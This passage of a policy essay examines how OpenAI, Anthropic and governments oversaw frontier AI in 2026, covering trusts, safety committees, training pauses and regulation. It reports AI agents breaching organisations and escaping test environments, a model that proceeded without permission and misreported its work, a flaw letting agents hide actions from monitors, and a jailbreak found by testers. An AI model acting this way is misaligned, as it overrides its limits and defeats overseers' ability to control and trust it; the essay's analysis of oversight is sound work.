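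It is hard to establish how much Anthropic tells its trust. loops found that the company had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and supposed that the trust could then act through its directors. The trust agreement itself was still private in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that its power, as described in the prospectus, is to choose directors, who would have to carry out the dismissal.

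The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or advised large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would rely more on the company's scientists than Kolter or Christiano need to rely on OpenAI's. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions and informed the board and the trust.

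The founders can abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approves, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. The second condition may add little, because the seven founders together already direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. If those votes count toward the shareholder majority, the trust's main protection is that any one founder can block its abolition. Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and board members will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

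Going public also made it easier for shareholders to take Anthropic's directors to court. Shareholders usually need a 2 percent stake to sue, which would be $30 billion of stock at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, but Delaware lets shareholders of a listed company sue with as little as $2 million of stock. Such a suit can still only require directors to weigh the public purpose.

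### The pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in 2023 and included a promise to pause training more powerful models if the company did not have adequate safeguards for them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not include that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

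The company made the familiar argument that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause was useful even to people who never expected the company to keep it, because a trustee or director could compare the company's safeguards with a written standard and say that the condition for a pause had been met. Now a director who wants a pause has to argue about how far ahead Anthropic is and what its rivals would do, and the managers who want to continue know much more about both. The revision also showed that all voluntary safety frameworks are limited because the companies that have to obey them can rewrite them.

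### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no equivalent of the Foundation or the trust. Google DeepMind has a published safety framework and internal councils that review its models, but it is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds well over half of its shareholder votes. xAI is part of SpaceX, whose recent stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

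All three companies have their own safety frameworks, but company executives apply them. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent board committee at each company that signed it. At Meta or SpaceX, the committee's members would owe their seats to the person they might need to overrule.

A founder with this much power can stop a dangerous project at once, and shareholders can't make him restart it, but he can also ignore warnings for a long time. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings.

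### An order to halt

Suppose a company's testers find that its newly finished model hides some of its actions when there is no sign that anyone is watching. A competitor will release a similar model within a month. A safety committee orders the company to delay the release for six months, and the chief executive thinks this is a serious mistake.

At OpenAI, the order would have a firm legal basis. Altman could argue for a compromise, such as a release to a few hundred trusted customers, but he couldn't lawfully release the model over the committee's objection. If he tried, the Foundation could enforce its contract or replace the company's directors, and the attorney general could go to court. The staff would also have less reason to revolt than they had in 2023, because their shares might lose value during a six-month delay, but they wouldn't lose their chief executive.

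The other directors would be a greater threat to the committee. The Foundation's board defined the committee's authority and could narrow it after notifying the attorney general, and it might also change the members. California's memorandum requires the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board, but it does not protect Kolter or Christiano by name. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, so the removal of members would probably not stay secret, but notice alone would not prevent it.

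The company could also comply with the order and wait for it to expire. If the committee had stopped only the release, OpenAI's researchers could keep using the model internally, perhaps to help build its successor. After six months the committee would have the same argument about a more capable model.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee would probably need the board's support to halt a release, since press accounts of the prospectus don't describe the committee having that power on its own. If the trust's three directors voted for a halt and the three the founders can elect voted against, the seventh director would decide. The halt would stand if the seventh supported it, and the founders could not use their votes to remove the trust's directors. If the seventh opposed it, the trust could replace that director only with the nominating committee's agreement.

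The founders' last resort would be to abolish the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They would have a strong financial motive. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock when the company went public, or about $44 million each on average. If a halt cut the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

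The trustees have no such stake, but the rule doesn't extend to the directors they elect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that before the flotation, Liddell expressed interest in buying about $3 million of shares, as did a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, another of the trust's directors, for an amount not given here. That is small for people of their wealth, and Hastings could not take the fund's money back for himself. It would still have been simpler to bar directors from the share sale, since they may have to vote for a costly delay.

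An internal committee at Google, Meta or SpaceX could advise a halt, but executives could quickly overrule it, and only a few founders have enough shareholder votes to overrule the executives. A halt that Zuckerberg or Musk supported at his own company would be very secure, but if he opposed it, it would not happen, and the committee's members could only resign or speak out.

### Better designs without an open fight

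There is a good case that OpenAI learned from 2023. The old board could do little about a chief executive it distrusted except dismiss him, which turned a dispute about honesty into a threat to the whole company. The safety committee can delay a model without dismissing anyone. Its chair is a technical expert who does not sit on the company's board, a rule excludes shareholders' profits from safety decisions, and a state official can go to court. If Kolter's account is right, the committee has already delayed releases, while no one has shown that the 2023 board did.

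Anthropic's design guards better against a rash board than against a reckless chief executive. In November 2023 its investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He may well have been right. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, and its three directors need a fourth vote to do so. The founders' control protects the company from outside investors who want it to hurry, and the prospectus warns those investors that the company may act against their financial interests. The design protects the public from the founders only to the extent that the trust can resist them.

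But no outsider has seen either design hold in an open conflict. Kolter said that nobody resisted his committee's requests, so those delays show that it can learn of a problem, judge it and give an order, but not that its order would survive determined opposition. OpenAI's board also looked powerful, but its power did not hold up the weekend the board used it. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who expects Anthropic's real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

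The designs have not yet faced such a test, but that does not mean they must fail. There may be no open fight because everyone obeys the committee's orders, or because managers expect to lose and give way early. But managers will also report no conflict if the committee rarely gives them an order they dislike. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know what the committee asked for, what the company wanted to do instead and who changed their mind. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover the committee's interventions, its resources and its role before the July attack in the first annual mission report that the memorandum requires. Anthropic has made no comparable promise to a state, so outsiders who want the same facts about its trust have to ask the company.

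## Who applied the brakes in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work, though no safety committee or trust has yet had to win an open dispute over a model. Most of the halts followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, acted outside their permitted scope and reached real organisations' systems. The dates show how quickly each company noticed, how quickly it told the public and how long it stopped work.

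### How long the companies took to notice

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and had said so publicly by 22 July. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the agents reached a limited set of data and several accounts.

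OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that it was the attacker. By then the victim had been warning the public for four days. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own case. On 30 July it said that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest evaluations took place in April, so the public learned of them at least 91 days later. OpenAI's admission about a week before Anthropic's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

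A third case involved an experimental OpenAI model that gained access to a database of Australia's health system. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) both mention it, but neither dates the access, its discovery or the warning to Australia, so readers can't calculate any delay from these reports.

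OpenAI did much better at noticing the next incident. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI included the incident in a report dated 25 September.

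| Case | Began | Company noticed | Public told | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; by 22 July by OpenAI | 5 days; up to 11 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | No date given | 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| Australian health database | No date given | No date given | By late September | Unknown |
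| OpenAI's research model | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September | 5 days |

The problem in September was noticed quickly, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI had adopted in August, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the rule covered this alert, the stop came roughly two hours late. Exame reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed to start, which confused the people responding. OpenAI says it has since added two independent barriers, either of which would have prevented the access.

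The known cases are also a small part of the total. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of those incidents have no public dates, and these undated incidents may include the ones that took longest to find.

### Four halts

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, 38 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The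 pause was therefore partly a response to a danger that had not yet caused harm.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

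Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It described both measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after it disclosed the breaches.

OpenAI's September halt was broader than its August one. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that after the research model reached the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them internally with tools. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found several, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October.

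The fourth halt came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT in October as planned (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes misreported what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says it showed more deception than its predecessor. A different model was involved in the incident of 20 September.

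It is harder to establish who decided on these halts. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman describes the August pause as the company's decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the press why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman or someone he designates normally decides on releases, so one of them probably decided to shelve the model. EdexLive, The Tribune and Mint do not mention an order from the board or the Safety and Security Committee.

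The committee may have acted in private, as it did with the two delays that Kolter described in court. Executives might also have stopped work because they expected the committee to object. But on the public evidence, the people who run OpenAI decided each time to stop its work and when to resume it. Anthropic also announced its measures as its own, and there is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordered them.

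### Real restraint, but at the executives' choice

Those who see real restraint in these halts can point to the expense and delay. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards required substantial engineering and, according to OpenAI, caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. The expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI hasn't published the total cost.

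The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer used the model. The day before its annual developer conference, it gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks. According to The Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry down.

Jain explained that OpenAI had made the model more persistent so that it would not give up on difficult tasks, but that a persistent model is also more likely to do things it is not allowed to do. Someone who only wanted to sell a hard-working agent might have accepted that risk.

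Yet safety and profit did not conflict as sharply here as they might have. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also still selling GPT-6 Astra, so it could keep its customers while it fixed the successor. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety researchers thought dangerous, with a competitor about to release something similar.

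On the less generous reading, the laboratories slowed down only after they had harmed someone. This fits Anthropic's measures, which followed breaches of real organisations, better than OpenAI's August pause, which was also partly a response to the evidence about Astra. In September, OpenAI stopped more work over a smaller incident, an unauthorised visit to a public chatbot, which did little damage in itself. The company's standards for stopping may therefore have become stricter over the summer. According to Exame, it had also acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to earlier containment failures.

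The strongest evidence for this reading is how the halts ended. OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were good enough to restart training on 1 October. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so outsiders who believed during those 22 days that training was still halted were wrong.

On 22 October METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A bank that a supervisor has closed cannot reopen just because its managers say they have fixed its problems.

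Five days before the September incident, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor the system and that it will do what they intend. This standard is demanding, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own case is credible.

The halts count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a laboratory to slow down. OpenAI slowed down twice in two months, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up. But the halts do not show that anyone could have made OpenAI slow down if Altman had refused. The pauses in training also lasted only 14 and 11 days, and a laboratory can accept delays that short much more easily than a six-month one.

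### Staff who warned and staff who left

Employees might also restrain a laboratory from inside, but in 2023 a letter from OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. The following year, some of the employees who cared most about safety left.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the company dissolved it when they left. Fortune (2024) reports that Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation the following week.

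On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with directors and regulators, and not to punish employees who go public when other channels fail. They did not demand that any company stop a model.

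Resigning is a weak way to restrain a company. The person who leaves can warn the public, but the company loses a critic and keeps the power to decide. If the most worried employees leave first, their remaining colleagues may be less willing to object next time.

A resignation can still have an effect if enough people hear about it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message had more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. By 11 September Altman had told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) links this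 shift to the public warnings and resignations and to the incidents with agents. The order of events fits that explanation, but the incidents alone might have been enough to cause the shift.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest staff letter of 2026, asked the United States in July to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Import AI 467*, Clark puts the number of signatories at about 1,337, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the subject.

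The statement says that society may need "the option to buy time", but it does not call for a pause. It also says that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because many of the most senior managers had signed it, the statement put little pressure on management. It is evidence that people on both sides of the usual argument between staff and management think their companies need somebody else to set the pace.

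The number of signatures also doesn't show that most employees would support a halt. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in November, so the 1,337 signatories would be only about a quarter of its staff even if they all worked there.

### How employees made Greg Brockman back down

In 2026 OpenAI's employees won a dispute with Greg Brockman, the company's president and one of its founders. Brockman had committed $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. Super PACs are political organisations that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Brockman and his wife Anna had paid half of the money when employees began to object.

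Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement on AI policy for employees. In the statement, OpenAI criticised the super PAC's tactics and said that no outside political group spoke for the company.

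Several researchers welcomed the statement, but Transformer found that it left out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. A month earlier, the head of an affiliated group had also described OpenAI as one of his funders in a text message. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Employees had the same problem as the old board, because they relied on managers to tell them what the managers were doing.

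The pressure continued after the statement. Employees warned on the company's internal Slack that the connection was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to rivals such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which drew on the leaked messages that Lovely published. Around the start of October, Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

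He gave in about a month before the midterm elections, when the super PAC already had the first $25 million. Still, the employees stopped money that would have helped defeat supporters of AI regulation. They protected an outside check on their own company, which employees of any business rarely do.

### Why the same staff can help or hinder

Employees had power in 2026 for much the same reason as in 2023: another company would hire them at once. In 2023 that company was Microsoft (Fortune, 2023), and in 2026 it would probably have been Anthropic.

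The two conflicts differed in how much people stood to lose. In 2023 employees believed that the board's decision might destroy the company, and with it the share sale that many of them were waiting for. In 2026 they risked very little by objecting to Brockman's donation, and had something to gain if OpenAI's reputation improved. Brockman also lost little by giving way, since the payment he cancelled was less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $30 billion that he told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth.

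The employees also found Brockman's conduct easier to judge than Altman's, because anyone could look up the donation and see how the super PAC campaigned. In November 2023, the directors gave no example of what Altman had done wrong, so employees had to decide whether to believe an accusation against a leader they knew.

The effect of a threat to leave also depends on which company would hire the staff. Threatening to join a laboratory with a better reputation for safety puts pressure on managers to be more careful, while threatening to follow a dismissed chief executive to a company that will let him continue has the opposite effect.

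Employees are therefore most likely to act as a check when they can see what is wrong and correcting it requires little sacrifice from them. They are most likely to undo a check when an overseer stops work they believe in, threatens the value of their shares and doesn't explain why. A long halt to work on a promising model could easily meet all three of these conditions.

The pauses in August and September were short and had the chief executive's support, so they did not test whether staff would support an overseer who imposed a longer halt. To keep staff on its side, such an overseer would do best to publish its reasons at once and protect employees from some of the financial loss, for example by postponing a share sale instead of cancelling it. Employees might still leave.

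### Amodei's call and the promises that followed

In September the chief executives said that they could not solve the problem one company at a time. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his own company.

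Embedded evaluators could help most by learning what is happening inside a lab, which is the part of oversight that outsiders do worst. They might have noticed that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October and, if their contract allowed it, told the public three weeks before the company did. They could also have checked the repairs first. They would give directors, regulators and the press better information, but they cannot order a halt.

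OpenAI did not sign the agreements with its four assessors until 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. In that time, one of its models reached the internet without permission, and the company stopped and restarted training and shelved a release.

The second step was harder, because a company that slows down needs to know that the others are doing the same. Siddiqui doubted that Altman would easily get his competitors to agree even to a voluntary pause.

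## Whether company failures say anything about public institutions

The main objection to the fourth premise, that public bodies share the causes of the boards' failures, is that a government can require all companies to slow down when none will do so alone. Company boards are a tiny part of what people mean by human institutions, and the usual response when boards fail is to pass a law.

For example, the directors and outside auditors of the energy company Enron let misleading accounts through until the company went bankrupt in December 2001. Few people concluded that overseeing a large company's books was impossible. Within eight months, Congress had created a public board that inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from the work.

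Congress had advantages in 2002 that it lacks with AI. Accountants already broadly agreed on what honest accounts looked like, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had policed markets since 1934. Public bodies need not have the same weaknesses as a company's board, but whether they do when overseeing AI depends on what they can now learn, judge, order and enforce.

### Europe's powers

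On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual sales of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion. Companies must also report serious incidents and have outside experts test their most capable models.

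So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their agents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November, 118 days after OpenAI's agents first attacked Hugging Face, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

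Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Commission may not be able to regulate models during testing, when oversight matters most. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, but the agents broke out during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On this reading, the regulator can act only after containment has failed, which may be soon enough for a break-in at a software company but could be too late for a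 superintelligence.

### State laws and attorneys general

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, less than a thousandth of the European fine in the example above. The law gives officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

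SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents reached data and accounts but hurt nobody, might therefore not have to be reported.

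New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the incidents of 2026. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers proposed to build on both laws by verifying that companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer. A fine for breaking a safety framework deters a company much less if nobody outside can tell whether the company broke it.

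The states have had more effect through charity law, which is older. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used it to change OpenAI's restructuring without needing an AI statute, and the non-profit kept control of the company. But they could do this only because OpenAI began as a charity, and they have no such power over Google, Meta or xAI.

Hashim thought three years from ChatGPT to SB 53 was far too slow for the dangers Amodei described. It was quick by the usual standard for a new technology. Congress did not pass a general car-safety law until 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T. Both judgments can be right, because a legislature can act faster than usual and still be slower than the laboratories.

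### Testers who work by invitation

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. They are now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both employ or consult people who can test a frontier model before its release, but neither can require a company to hand over a model, forbid a release or fine anyone.

In the spring of 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting round the model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. In Transformer, Hashim acknowledged that the updated safeguards might work but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

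The companies also choose which officials see their models. That spring the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they had also been left out.

Testing by invitation can still improve a model when its developer wants help. It is least useful when the developer has something to hide, because the developer can decline the test or ignore the result.

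### What Washington set up in the autumn

Congress has not passed a law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, as WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. Federal officials therefore rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can sue a company that has misled its customers about safeguards. Its usual remedy is an order to change the company's conduct, with fines for violations. However, a company's honesty with its customers does not ensure that anyone can control its model.

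The voluntary White House accord of 29 September added internal checks and outside auditors but no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Five days after the signing, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and its other leaders include the FTC's chairman.

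The force was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will also review how agencies find out about AI-related breaches and recommend ways to respond, including under existing law. So the United States was still working out how its officials should learn of an incident like the July attack. So far the force's job is to coordinate and advise, and it has no announced power to give a laboratory orders.

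Trump also told the force to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton, like a laboratory's chief executive, therefore answers for both growth and safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of duties, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought the promoters had made the regulators too lenient.

### The order that switched off two models

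The most forceful government intervention so far came at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

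Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, but the company obeyed. The government did not have the weakness that defeated OpenAI's directors, because no competitor could have restored access to the two models by hiring Anthropic's staff.

The government was much less impressive at judging the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The letter contained no details. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not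 conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. The order could have been a reasonable response to a real danger, an overreaction or a punishment, and outsiders lacked the evidence to tell which.

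The Commerce Department therefore repeated several of the OpenAI board's mistakes by acting suddenly, consulting few people and not explaining itself. It prevailed anyway because legal penalties backed its decision, or at least appeared to. This should worry supporters of strong public oversight as much as it encourages them, because an overseer that can enforce a bad decision needs a better way of making decisions than a board that cannot.

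The order's legal basis is doubtful. The department used export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, and had never used it to control access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer but never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. The R Street Institute raises the practical objection that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a few places.

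Two weeks after the first letter, the department let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press. By then Anthropic itself wanted a clearer law. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, days before the first letter arrived.

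### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two leaders did not sign a formal AI agreement.

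The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered it. But after the September summit it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. An American official would also have to know what the agents were doing, and in July OpenAI went nine days without knowing what its own agents were doing.

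Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise covers the use of weapons and doesn't limit how capable a model either country may train.

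| Arrangement | Start | What officials can learn | What they can order or impose | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Can demand information and evaluate models | Restrictions on access; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Information requests; formal proceedings planned |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies publish frameworks to comply |
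| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in effect |
| UK and US testing institutes | Announced November 2023 | What companies choose to share | Nothing | Tests of new models before release |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Can compel documents | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices | Inquiry opened |
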